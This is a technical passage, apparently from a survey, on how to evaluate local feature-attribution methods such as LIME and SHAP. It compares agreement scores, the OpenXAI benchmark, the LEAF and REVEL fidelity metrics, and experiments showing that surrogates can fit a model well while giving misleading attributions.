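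Eshbaugh's second experiment trained a network and its surrogate on California house prices, using districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate matched the network about equally well there and in the richest tenth, with an R² of about 0.65 in both. The surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range, but 0.086 smaller in the richest tenth. A high fidelity score therefore doesn't show whether the network, or the explanation of it, is right about house prices.

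## Scoring the agreement between an explanation and the truth

A tester who has a ground truth still has to reduce two lists of numbers to one score, and the choice of score can decide which explanation looks better. Suppose the true importances of three features are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and two methods give these explanations:

- A: (0.34, 0.33, 0.32)
- B: (0.5, 0.2, 0.3)

A puts the features in the right order but makes them look almost equally important. B is exactly right about the first feature but swaps the other two. The last column of the table is the average score of an explanation that contains the true numbers in random order.

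| Score | A | B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 0.202 | 0.141 | 0.266 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.945 | 0.974 | 0.877 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement, top 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

B is better on the first two scores and A is better on the other four. On top-2 overlap, B does worse than a random order does on average.

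### Distance and cosine similarity

Write t for the truth and e for the explanation. The Euclidean distance between them is

distance = √ Σ (e_j − t_j)²

For A, the distance is √(0.16² + 0.03² + 0.12²) = 0.202. The distance depends on the units of both lists. On a linear model, default LIME gives about 4/3 of each centred contribution. If the truth consists of centred contributions, LIME's explanation would be (0.667, 0.4, 0.267). All its proportions are right, but its distance from the truth is 0.205, slightly worse than A's.

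Practitioners are aware of this problem. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 24 of them said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable.

Cosine similarity removes the overall size:

cosine = Σ e_j·t_j / (√Σ e_j² · √Σ t_j²)

The explanation whose values are each 4/3 of the true ones now gets a cosine of 1. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length before measuring the distance would also remove the difference in scale. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024), which scores the importance of training examples rather than features, points out that the squared distance is then equivalent to the cosine. It equals 2 − 2·cosine, so both measures rank explanations in the same order.

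High cosines are easy to get when all the numbers are positive. An explanation that gives the three features equal importance has a cosine of 0.937, barely below A's 0.945, although it doesn't distinguish between them. Pearson correlation avoids this by first subtracting each list's average. It ranks A (0.98) above B (0.79), the reverse of the cosine's order, even though both scores use the sizes of the numbers. Most of A is a constant shared by all three features, which lowers its cosine but doesn't affect its Pearson correlation.

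### Rank correlation

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the features. With F features and no ties, it is

1 − 6·Σd² / (F·(F² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Because the sizes drop out, a tester can compare methods that use different units. Akhavan Rahnama suggests rank-based scores for tabular data partly for this reason, and partly because users usually see the features sorted by importance.

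But tiny differences can change Spearman's correlation a great deal. The numbers in A are only 0.01 apart, and LIME's numbers vary from run to run. If a second run gave (0.32, 0.33, 0.34), Spearman's correlation would fall from 1 to −1, while the cosine would fall only from 0.945 to 0.928.

Spearman's correlation also gives every position the same weight, which fits poorly with the argument about sorted lists. B swaps the second and third features and scores 0.5. The explanation (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) swaps the first and second and also scores 0.5, although it would mislead a user who reads from the top about the main reason. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024), which compares explanations of text models, includes rank-biased overlap, a score that puts more weight on the top of the list. It measures the proportion of features the two lists share in their first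 place, first two places, first three places and so on, and gives each step less weight than the one before. If the weights halve at each step and add up to 1, B scores 0.86 and the other explanation 0.43.

### Top features, positions and signs

Krishna and colleagues asked their interviewees what would count as a disagreement between two explanations. In 2022, 21 of the 25 named different top features, 19 named different signs, 18 named a different order among the top features and 16 named a different order between particular features of interest. One data scientist described two explanations of a refused loan, one with bankruptcy counting towards refusal and the other with it counting against. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six scores. One is Spearman's correlation, and the others are:

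- Feature agreement, or top-k overlap, is the number of features that appear in the top k of both lists, divided by k.
- Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign in both lists.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order.

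Top-k overlap depends only on which features are in the top k, not on their order. Its value can change with k. In the example, B scores 1 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3. The interviewees said they usually look at the top five to ten features. On a dataset with only seven features, a random explanation would score 0.71 on average for k = 5.

Rank agreement is very strict. If an explanation of 20 features swaps neighbouring features in the ranking (first with second, third with fourth and so on), its Spearman correlation is still 0.985, but its rank agreement over all 20 features is zero.

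Sign agreement detects errors that testers miss when they rank features by absolute size, as they often do. Suppose the true importances are (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and an explanation gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The ranks of the absolute values match perfectly, but sign agreement over the three features is 0.67. The error also lowers the cosine to 0.53.

Krishna and colleagues designed these scores to compare one explanation with another. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which makes agreement between explanations a training goal, uses all six. Two explanations can agree and both be wrong, so the scores measure faithfulness only when one of the explanations is a ground truth.

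### Chance and irrelevant features

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a random explanation would get. If an explanation orders F features at random, its expected top-k overlap is k/F and its expected rank agreement is 1/F. If its signs are random too, the versions of these scores that also require matching signs are half as large on average. Pairwise agreement averages 0.5. Spearman's correlation averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(F − 1), or 0.23 for 20 features. With three features, half of all possible orders have a Spearman's correlation of at least 0.5, so B's 0.5 is no evidence that its method captures anything about the model.

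The cosine expected by chance depends on whether the tester keeps the signs. Two random lists of positive and negative numbers have a cosine close to zero when there are many features. That low baseline makes a moderate score easier to interpret, although *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) cites it as a reason to reject the cosine for high-dimensional explanations and uses a correlation instead. Dropping the signs is a bigger problem, because two lists of random numbers from a normal distribution then have an average cosine of about 0.64.

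Irrelevant features are a particular problem for rank correlation. Suppose five features matter, and an explanation ranks those five first, in the right order, and the rest at random. The table shows the explanation's average Spearman correlation with the true importances when those of the other features are exactly zero, and when they are tiny but all different, as they often are in a trained model.

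| Irrelevant features | True importances all zero | True importances tiny but different |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 45 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The explanation makes no mistake that a user would care about, and its top-5 overlap is 1 in every case. The random order of the 15 irrelevant features, which have tiny importance, typically changes the score by about 0.11, whereas reversing the order of the five important features would lower it by only 0.03.

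In the 2026 benchmark with 20 features, Katakam reports three scores to avoid relying on ranks alone. On the linear rule, LIME had a higher top-k overlap (0.915) than Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG (0.895), but a slightly lower Spearman correlation. Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The methods differed much more clearly in the share of importance they gave to irrelevant features, which was 7% for AGOP-IxG, less than half of LIME's share.

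On the interaction rule, LIME's top-k overlap was 0.367, little better than the 0.30 expected from a random explanation when six of the 20 features are informative. But each class's score uses only three or four of those six features. If the ground truth comes from the predicted class's score, as it does for the linear rule, the true top six includes features tied at zero, and even a perfect explanation could miss them.

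### When the score and the scaling change the winner

The large test by Rahnama and colleagues shows these effects on real data. In the 2023 results for linear regression, SHAP scored highest under Spearman's correlation, cosine similarity and Euclidean similarity. Under Euclidean similarity, however, SHAP, LIME and permutation importance scored almost equally well, and permutation importance could score higher than LIME.

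For the classifiers, the best-scoring method depended on the score and the scaling of the data. In the 2023 results for logistic regression, LIME came first by Euclidean similarity when the features had min-max or robust scaling. In the 2021 preprint, which used Spearman's correlation, SHAP was well ahead with both kinds of scaling. Because scaling moves a feature's zero point, it can change the distance even when the explanation stays the same. Suppose a feature has a mean of 50, a minimum of 20 and a weight of 0.1. At a value of 60, its contribution is 1 after standardisation and 4 after min-max scaling. A method that returns 1 both times has a distance of 0 with standardisation and 3 with min-max scaling.

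The formula used to turn distance into similarity can also affect the scores. In a worked example, Akhavan Rahnama defines Euclidean similarity as 1/(ε + d), where d is the distance and ε is almost zero. If the 2023 averages used this formula, a few nearly perfect explanations could outweigh all the others. A method with distances of 0.001 and 1 on two inputs would average a similarity of about 500, while a method with distances of 0.1 on both would average 10.

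Rahnama and colleagues argue for Spearman's correlation on tabular data and advise testers to choose a score that suits how the explanation will be used. In the opening example, explanation A would be better for a lender who must list reasons in order, and explanation B for an analyst who wants to know how much the main factor mattered. Reporting both kinds of score, rather than a single average, would show this difference.

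### OpenXAI

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a public benchmark built around the agreement scores. It contains seven real tabular datasets on credit, income, reoffending and health, with 768 to 102,209 rows each, and one synthetic dataset. Each dataset comes with a trained logistic regression and a trained neural network with two hidden layers.

The OpenXAI benchmark covers LIME, SHAP and four methods that use the model's gradient: the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients. It also includes random explanations for comparison. Researchers can submit new methods to public leaderboards. Besides the agreement scores, OpenXAI measures how predictions change when the inputs change, how stable explanations are and whether their quality differs between groups of people.

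#### The synthetic clusters

The synthetic data are meant to ensure that an accurate model uses the planted features. The generator, SynthGauss, places ten well-separated clusters in a space of 20 features. Within each cluster the features are independent and normally distributed. Each cluster has its own random weights between −1 and 1 and its own mask, which keeps each feature with probability 0.25. An input gets label 1 if the weighted sum of its kept features is above the median for the whole dataset. The mask is the ground truth for every input in the cluster.

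A model can be accurate without following the planted truth in every cluster. Agarwal and colleagues conclude otherwise, but the proof they offer covers only the most accurate possible model. Suppose a cluster is centred at 6 on feature 1, which has a weight of 0.8, and at zero on four other unmasked features, which each have a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum averages 4.8 with a standard deviation of about 1.3. If the median for the dataset is near zero, almost every input in the cluster has label 1. A model could ignore the other four features there and lose almost no accuracy, even though the planted truth lists them. The trained models are also some way from the best possible accuracy, with the neural network getting 90% of the synthetic labels right and the logistic regression 82%.

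#### The results

The published agreement scores do not use the planted masks. They compare explanations of the logistic regressions with the regressions' own coefficients, even on the synthetic data. OpenXAI reports no agreement scores for the neural networks. In the revised results of the 2022 benchmark, the average Spearman correlations over up to 1,000 test inputs were:

| Dataset | Plain gradient | LIME | SHAP | Gradient times input | Random |
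|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.868 | 0.895 | 0.008 |
| German Credit | 1.000 | 0.995 | −0.001 | 0.122 | 0.000 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.002 |
| Adult Income | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.319 | 0.215 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.287 | 0.320 | 0.009 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.000 | 0.920 | −0.053 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| Pima Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.986 | −0.047 | −0.047 | −0.076 |
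| Framingham Heart | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.208 | 0.280 | −0.013 |

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also scored 1.000 on every dataset. LIME came close, and SHAP was no better than random numbers on three of the datasets.

On the synthetic data in 2022, LIME scored 0.973 on rank correlation but only 0.433 on rank agreement, which is stricter. Swapping a few neighbouring features in the ranking is enough to produce this gap.

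The scores for random explanations suggest that the published top-k scores average only over values of k up to about a quarter of the number of features, although they are described as averaging over all values of k. Averaging over all values would give random explanations a feature agreement of about 0.5. On HELOC, which has 23 features, their revised 2022 score is 0.149, close to the 0.152 expected if k runs only from 1 to 6. The other datasets fit the same pattern. A reader who took 0.5 as the chance level would therefore misjudge the published scores.

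Sign agreement appears to have exposed a software fault. In the original 2022 results on the Framingham data, the plain gradient ranked the features perfectly but had a sign agreement of 0.022. That should be impossible, because the gradient of a logistic regression always has the same signs as its coefficients. The low score would make sense if the software returned absolute values. The revised score is 1.000.

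### Why a coefficient truth favours gradients

Let p be the probability that a logistic regression gives and w_j the coefficient of feature j. The slope of the probability with respect to that feature is

p·(1 − p)·w_j

The factor p·(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature. If the running example, 2·x1 − x2 + 3·x3 = 1.5, gives the log-odds, then p is 0.82 and the factor is 0.149. The gradient is (0.298, −0.149, 0.447), which has the same order, signs and proportions as the coefficients (2, −1, 3). The agreement scores do not depend on this factor, so the plain gradient gets a perfect score on any logistic regression. SmoothGrad does too, because it averages gradients that are all proportional to the coefficients.

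Integrated Gradients gets its perfect score because of a setting in OpenXAI. The method normally multiplies the average slope between a baseline and the input by the difference between them to give contributions, but OpenXAI turns this multiplication off, leaving only the average slopes. With the multiplication on and a baseline of zero, the explanation of the running example would be proportional to (1, −2.5, 3). Its Spearman correlation with the coefficients, with both ranked by absolute size, would fall from 1 to 0.5.

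The gradient times the input also uses exact gradients, yet it scored about as badly as SHAP, so access to the gradient cannot explain the difference between good and bad scores. The methods that did well return slopes, whereas those that did badly return contributions. If SHAP's baseline is zero, the default in the software that OpenXAI uses, then SHAP and the gradient times the input both estimate weight times value, which would explain their similar scores.

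LIME's good results also depend on its settings. OpenXAI turns binning off and draws samples close to the input, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so LIME estimates slopes. With its default binning, LIME ranked the features of the running example in the reverse order of the coefficients. The benchmark therefore supports only the conclusion that, of the methods tested, those set up to estimate slopes recover the slopes of a logistic regression. It is not evidence that SHAP fails to recover contributions.

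### Can one vector be a local truth?

Rahnama and colleagues criticized OpenXAI, arguing that coefficients describe the whole model rather than one prediction. If two applicants have very different incomes, income may have raised one applicant's score and lowered the other's, and the coefficient cannot show this.

The best reply is that a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so a ground truth based on slopes need not differ between inputs. The slope of the probability does vary, and is about 15 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.82. But it changes by the same factor for every feature, so using it as the ground truth would not change any agreement score.

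Because the right answer is the same for every input, the benchmark still cannot show whether an explanation adapts to the input, as a local method's explanation should. A method could fit one logistic regression to the model's predictions, return its coefficients for every input, and get a nearly perfect score. To test whether explanations adapt, researchers need models whose slopes vary across inputs, such as neural networks, for which OpenXAI has no agreement scores.

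### What later toolkits changed

XAI-Units, the 2025 collection of hand-built networks, extends the idea of a complete benchmark beyond logistic regression. Lee and colleagues contrast it with OpenXAI, which uses models trained on real data, and with Quantus, a library of metrics without datasets. XAI-Units gives testers more control over what the model does. It handles tables, images and text, and supports large language models. Its ground truth can differ between inputs, but it depends on the benchmark's rule for dividing interactions between features.

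*XAI_EVALS* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package, xai_evals, that explains models of tabular and image data with SHAP, LIME and gradient methods. It scores the explanations without ground truth, by changing inputs, adding noise or counting the features with nonzero importance. These scores work on any model, including one whose true importances are unknown. Seven of OpenXAI's eight datasets are real, although Seth and colleagues say that its reliance on synthetic data makes its findings hard to generalise. Its reliance on logistic regression for the agreement scores is a greater limitation.

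Some of the package's published formulas need checking before use. The formula for faithfulness on tabular data averages the absolute change in output times the absolute importance of each feature, so it cannot be negative. Yet the example output for the Iris dataset is −0.568. The formula for monotonicity gives the share of adjacent column pairs whose importances have the same sign. It does not use the model's output, and the result depends on the order of the columns. For the contributions (1, −2.5, 3) the result is 0, but swapping the last two columns changes it to 0.5.

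*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) argues that existing ground truths for tabular data are often global or do not work across different explanation methods. It tries to build a local ground truth from known functions of the features, deriving each feature's importance by intervening on that feature. When the function is nonlinear, the importances can vary between inputs, which answers the objection to OpenXAI's constant vector. But an intervention replaces the feature's value with another, so the ground truth still depends on the baseline the tester chooses.

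## How well the linear surrogate imitates the model

Surrogate fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's. Unlike most of the tests so far, it needs no ground truth, so anyone who can query the model can measure it. But a surrogate can match the outputs well and still give misleading feature attributions.

### Measuring the match

The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample a neighbourhood of n artificial inputs z around the explained input x. These should be fresh samples, because a surrogate may fit the ones it was trained on too closely.
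2. Compute the model's output f(z) and the surrogate's output g(z) for each.
3. Summarise the differences in one score.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) gives the typical difference in the units of the output:

RMSE = √( Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / n )

Weighted R² compares the surrogate with a constant:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)·(f(z) − f̄)²

Here π(z) is the distance weight from LIME and f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting f̄, and a negative value means it does worse.

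For classifiers, testers often convert both outputs to classes and use the F1 score:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of samples that both the model and the surrogate classify as positive. FP is the number that only the surrogate classifies as positive, and FN is the number that only the model does.

All three scores depend on the neighbourhood. Suppose the model is f(z) = z² and the neighbourhood contains all values within a distance r of x, equally weighted. The best linear surrogate has slope 2x, and its scores are:

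| x | r | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.683 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0 |

At x = 1, the slope is 2 in both neighbourhoods, but R² falls from 0.984 to 0.625 when the neighbourhood widens. At x = 0, the best surrogate is a constant, so R² is zero even though the error is as small as in the first row. A low R² can therefore mean either that the surrogate is poor or that the model has no linear trend to capture, so it helps to report the RMSE as well.

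LIME's regression minimises the weighted squared error, which is the numerator of the fraction in R². The denominator does not depend on the surrogate, so LIME maximises weighted R², apart from the effects of its small ridge penalty and its limit on the number of features. A fidelity test in LIME's own neighbourhood therefore measures how close to linear the model is there, but it favours LIME in comparisons with methods that have a different aim.

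### What a neighbourhood average can hide

An average describes best the region where most of the samples fall, which may not be the region close to x. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. He picked 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided and fitted a logistic regression around each one, using samples with normally distributed noise. On fresh samples, the results were:

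| Distance from the explained input | Share of samples | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

Skill is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's error to the error of a constant prediction, so it is close to an unweighted R². Near the explained inputs, the surrogate's error was twice its overall average, and it did only slightly better than the constant prediction.

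The experiment is a hard case because all 50 inputs lay on the decision boundary and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 in data only about three units wide. The surrogates also weighted all samples equally, regardless of distance from the centre. LIME's default weights would help only modestly, since with two features a sample at distance 1 still has a weight of 0.41.

The neighbourhood may also contain inputs that cannot exist. Burger added normal noise to five numerical features of the Adult census data, and 73% of the samples broke a physical constraint, usually because the capital gain or loss was negative. Many people have zero for both, and noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three out of four samples drawn around these people. Noise that preserved the correlations between the features did no better. With a different set of six features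 that left out capital gains and losses, only 0.2% of the samples from LIME's own sampler broke a physical constraint. A surrogate's score on impossible inputs is weak evidence of how well it describes the model's behaviour on real people.

### LEAF's five metrics

LEAF, the 2021 testing framework by Amparore and colleagues, combines surrogate fidelity with four other metrics. It treats every explanation as a linear model, g(x) = w0 + w1·x1 + … + wF·xF. To get weights from SHAP, it divides each feature's SHAP value by the feature's distance from its background value.

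Conciseness is K, the maximum number of features the explanation may use. The tester chooses K rather than measuring it. LIME takes K as an input, while for SHAP the tester keeps only the K largest shares.

Local fidelity is the F1 score between the model's classes and the surrogate's in a neighbourhood sampled using LIME's method. Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour LIME. The credit model from the first section shows why. It gives one point per $1,000 of income up to 50 points, and the applicant earns $80,000. SHAP assigns income 15 points relative to a background with an average income of $45,000. LEAF divides those 15 points by the $35,000 difference in income, which gives a weight of 0.43 points per $1,000. At $70,000 this surrogate predicts 45.7 points, but the model still gives 50. SHAP's 15 points are correct, but the line LEAF builds from them fits badly near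 the applicant.

Local concordance compares the outputs at x alone:

local concordance = max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|)

SHAP's shares and the average output add up to the model's output, so its concordance is 1 if the explanation keeps every feature. A shortened explanation can score lower. In the running example, 2·x1 − x2 + 3·x3, SHAP starts from the average output of 2.7 and adds shares of 1, −2.5 and 0.3 to reach 1.5. If the explanation keeps only the two largest shares (K = 2), the sum is 1.2 and the concordance is 0.7. With K = 1, the sum is 0.2 and the concordance is 0.

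Reiteration similarity measures whether the method selects the same features when it explains the same input again. For two runs that select the sets A and B, the Jaccard similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. LEAF averages it over all pairs of runs. If two explanations of four features share three of them, J is 3/5. Repeatability is necessary if a user is to rely on a single run, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a method that always named the same four features would score 1.

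#### Prescriptivity

Prescriptivity measures how well an explanation works as a recipe for changing the prediction. Suppose the model outputs a probability and the boundary between its two classes is 1/2. The task is to find the smallest change h to the input that moves the surrogate's output to this boundary. A change h alters the output by w·h, the sum of each weight times the change in its feature, so h must satisfy

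w·h = 1/2 − g(x)

Any h has a part in the direction of w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes h longer without changing the output, so the shortest h does not have one. It must equal t·w for some number t. Substituting this gives t·||w||² = 1/2 − g(x), where ||w||² is the sum of the squared weights, and therefore

h = (1/2 − g(x)) · w / ||w||²

If the weights are 0.3 and 0.4 and g(x) is 0.8, then h is −0.3 × (0.3, 0.4) / 0.25 = (−0.36, −0.48). This lowers the surrogate's output by 0.108 + 0.192 = 0.3, as required.

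Amparore and colleagues print the formula with the inverse of each weight, h_i = (1/2 − g(x)) · w_i⁻¹. If the inverse is an ordinary reciprocal, the changes in the example are −1 and −0.75. Each lowers the output by 0.3, so together they overshoot the boundary and reach 0.2. With several features, the formula works only if the inverse means the pseudo-inverse of the whole weight vector, w / ||w||². The LEAF software probably uses the pseudo-inverse. In a 2021 example, it changed three features of a fictional heart patient and lowered a neural network's predicted risk from 0.81 to about 0.49. With reciprocals, the output of a surrogate that started at 0.81 would have fallen to −0.12.

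LEAF then compares the model and the surrogate at the new input x′ = x + h:

prescriptivity = max(0, 1 − |f(x′) − g(x′)| / C)

When the boundary is 1/2, C is also 1/2. If the model's output at x′ is 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8, even though the predicted class has not changed. A fairly high score therefore does not guarantee that the recipe works.

The recipe also depends on the units of measurement. If the second feature in the example is recorded in units ten times larger, its weight becomes 4. Converted back to the original units, the shortest change is then about −0.006 for the first feature and −0.75 for the second, so nearly all of it is in the second. Standardising the features first removes this dependence on units.

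In the heart example, the recipe included lowering systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. Amparore and colleagues warn that such a change alters the model's prediction but does not necessarily make the patient healthier, and that x′ may be an unrealistic input.

#### What LEAF found

In their main example, Amparore and colleagues (2021) explained a random forest that predicts from ten features whether someone is a frequent user of caffeine. They asked each method for four features and ran it 50 times. LIME had a local fidelity of 0.762, compared with 0.375 for SHAP. SHAP had higher local concordance (0.949 against 0.78) and better prescriptivity, and it selected the same features every time, while LIME's selection varied between runs.

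The scores differ because they test the surrogate in different places. SHAP's four largest shares brought its sum to 0.67, close to the forest's output of 0.72, which explains its concordance. SHAP's local fidelity was low because its line runs from the background to x rather than following the model around x.

The wider 2021 experiment covered four datasets: drug consumption (10 features), heart risk (15), breast cancer (30) and arrhythmia (279). Amparore and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a logistic regression, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a neural network and a support vector machine on each dataset. For each model, they explained 100 inputs, 50 times each.

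In 2021 tests on the drug data, LIME reached high local fidelity only for the linear classifier, the logistic regression and the random forest. Neither LIME nor SHAP imitated the neural network or the support vector machine well, and allowing more features hardly helped. Amparore and colleagues suggest using LEAF to choose a model that is easy to explain, but that model can be less accurate. On the drug data, the linear and logistic models had accuracies of 58% and 59%, compared with 90% for the neural network and 93% for the support vector machine. On the breast cancer data, choosing logistic regression would not have reduced accuracy, because it tied for the highest, at 98.6%.

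SHAP was perfectly repeatable on the drug data but not on the other datasets tested in 2021. Kernel SHAP gets the same answer each time with ten features because it can evaluate every feature set, but with 15 or more it has to sample the sets, so its shares change from run to run. Amparore and colleagues concluded that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general.

In another 2021 test, on 500 inputs from the heart-risk data, explanations from both methods tended to become less repeatable as the neural network grew, although explanations for some small networks were also unstable. Whether the network had classified the input correctly made little difference to repeatability.

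### The objections to LEAF and the REVEL metrics

Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models*, argue that LEAF's metrics are inconsistently designed, and propose a replacement for each:

| Aspect | LEAF | REVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | a limit of K features | Σ (1 − a) / (F − 1), where a is a feature's importance relative to the largest |
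| Match in the neighbourhood | F1 score | average of 1 − distance / C |
| Match at x | max(0, 1 − difference) | 1 − distance / C |
| Repeatability | overlap of selected features | cosine similarity of importances |
| Match after a change of class | nearest point on a fixed boundary | remove top features until the surrogate's class changes |

In the REVEL column, the distance is between the model's list of class probabilities and the surrogate's, and C is the largest possible distance between two such lists.

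The criticism of F1 is convincing. F1 treats outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 as a disagreement but 0.51 and 0.99 as a match. It also works poorly when nearly all samples in a neighbourhood belong to one class. Suppose the model puts 95 of 100 samples in one class and the surrogate puts all 100 in that class. F1 is then 0.97 if that class counts as positive and 0 if the other class does.

LEAF measures repeatability with an overlap score that ignores the signs of the weights, so two runs that select the same features get a perfect score even if income counts for the loan in one and against it in the other. Cosine similarity would penalise the change of sign.

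Sevillano-García and colleagues object that LEAF's local concordance can give the worst score before the disagreement is as large as possible, as it did in the running example with K = 1. This objection matters less because the LEAF and REVEL formulas agree when the model has two classes and the surrogate outputs a proper probability. For example, when the model gives 0.72 and 0.28 and the surrogate gives 0.5 and 0.5, the absolute differences add up to 0.44, C is 2, and REVEL's score is 0.78. LEAF's score is 1 − 0.22, which is also 0.78.

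With three or more classes, REVEL's version has an advantage because it uses all the probabilities. LEAF's prescriptivity has a problem in this case because an output of 1/2 need not mark a change of class. A class with a probability of 50% is still the predicted class if several others share the rest. LEAF's procedure also needs features that can change gradually, but image explanations usually treat each patch as either present or greyed out.

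REVEL's match scores are meant to be informative without a comparison between methods, but they lack a baseline. If the model's probability stays between 0.70 and 0.74 throughout the neighbourhood, a surrogate that always predicts 0.72 scores at least 0.98 without explaining anything. Its R² and Burger's skill score would both be about zero.

In their 2022 experiments, Sevillano-García and colleagues applied LIME to image classifiers and divided the images into more and more square patches. As the number of patches rose, the surrogate matched the model better in the neighbourhood, but its prescriptivity and repeatability fell. They attribute the better match to the neighbourhood itself. Hiding a small patch changes an image less than hiding a large one, so the samples were closer to the original image and the test was easier. They compared REVEL with LEAF only in theory, so no experiment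 shows the two leading to different conclusions on the same explanations.

### Matching outputs with the wrong coefficients

A surrogate can score well on every measure of fit and still attribute the model's output to the wrong features. Suppose the model is f = 2·x1, where x1 and x2 are the readings of the two thermometers from the discussion of the blame problem, which differ only by an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the R² of four surrogates in two neighbourhoods, one that keeps the relationship between the features and one that samples each feature independently with a standard deviation of 1.

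| Coefficients of x1 and x2 | R², relationship kept | R², sampled independently |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.990 | −1.0 |
| 5 and −3 | 0.978 | −3.5 |

When the features vary together, all four surrogates appear to imitate the model very well, but one attributes the output entirely to a feature the model never uses, and another gives that feature a negative coefficient. Sampling the features independently, as LIME does, exposes the wrong coefficients. But many of those samples combine values that never occur together in real data, so this check relies on testing the model on unrealistic inputs.

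Burger examined this trade-off with a random forest trained on six features of the Adult data. For each of 250 people, he built a neighbourhood from the 150 most similar training records and fitted LIME's regression to it. He then shuffled the columns within the neighbourhood, which kept each feature's values but broke the relationships between them. He scored every surrogate on the same 50 real people close to the one being explained:

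| Neighbourhood used for fitting | Mean squared error | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Real combinations | 0.0064 | – |
| Real combinations, drawn again | 0.0064 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 90.0% |

Shuffling all the columns changed the top feature for one person in five but barely changed the error. Random sampling explains part of the change in top features, since redrawing the neighbourhood alone changed the top feature for 8% of people. The experiment has no constant-prediction baseline for the error. If the forest's output varies little among similar people, many sets of coefficients would give a small error, and it would be less surprising that the error barely changed.

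LIME's sampler did worse on both counts. It draws from the whole training population rather than from similar people, and a separate check flagged 36% of its samples as unusual, compared with 4% of the real combinations. Burger cautions that LIME's sampler differs from the other neighbourhoods in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the larger error.

#### Separating real changes from noise

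*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) also used the Adult data but changed the input instead of the neighbourhood. Patel trained a random forest and, without retraining it, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the forest. He tried three, five and ten bands, of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time.

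LIME's median weighted R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, but with three bands of equal width, its coefficient for age changed 3.2 times as much as it does between two runs on unchanged data. A tester who looked only at R² would have missed this change. Banding alters how the output depends on age, so the change is not evidence that either coefficient is wrong. R² measures how well the surrogate fits whichever version it is explaining, and age is only one of twelve features.

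LIME's coefficient for age moved by more than its run-to-run variation in only two of the six conditions, both with three bands. The comparison with repeated runs is the most useful part of the study, because without it the smaller movements in the other four conditions could have been mistaken for effects of the banding. SHAP's share for age moved by 2.4 to 59 times its run-to-run variation across all six conditions. Patel notes that part of this may follow from the definition of SHAP, because its shares must add up to the output minus the average. They therefore have to absorb any change in the output, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it without affecting the coefficients.

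Banding barely changed the order of the features. The median Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the median overlap of the top three features was 100%. A user who looks only at which features rank highest would therefore see no difference, though one who compares the sizes of the numbers might.

Two other results from the study show that a good fit can mean little. SHAP's shares added up to the output almost perfectly in every run, but they do so by construction. When Patel turned on LIME's default binning, the median R² rose to about 0.62 because the surrogate was using different features, which recorded whether each value fell in the same bin as the person's own.

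### More flexible surrogates

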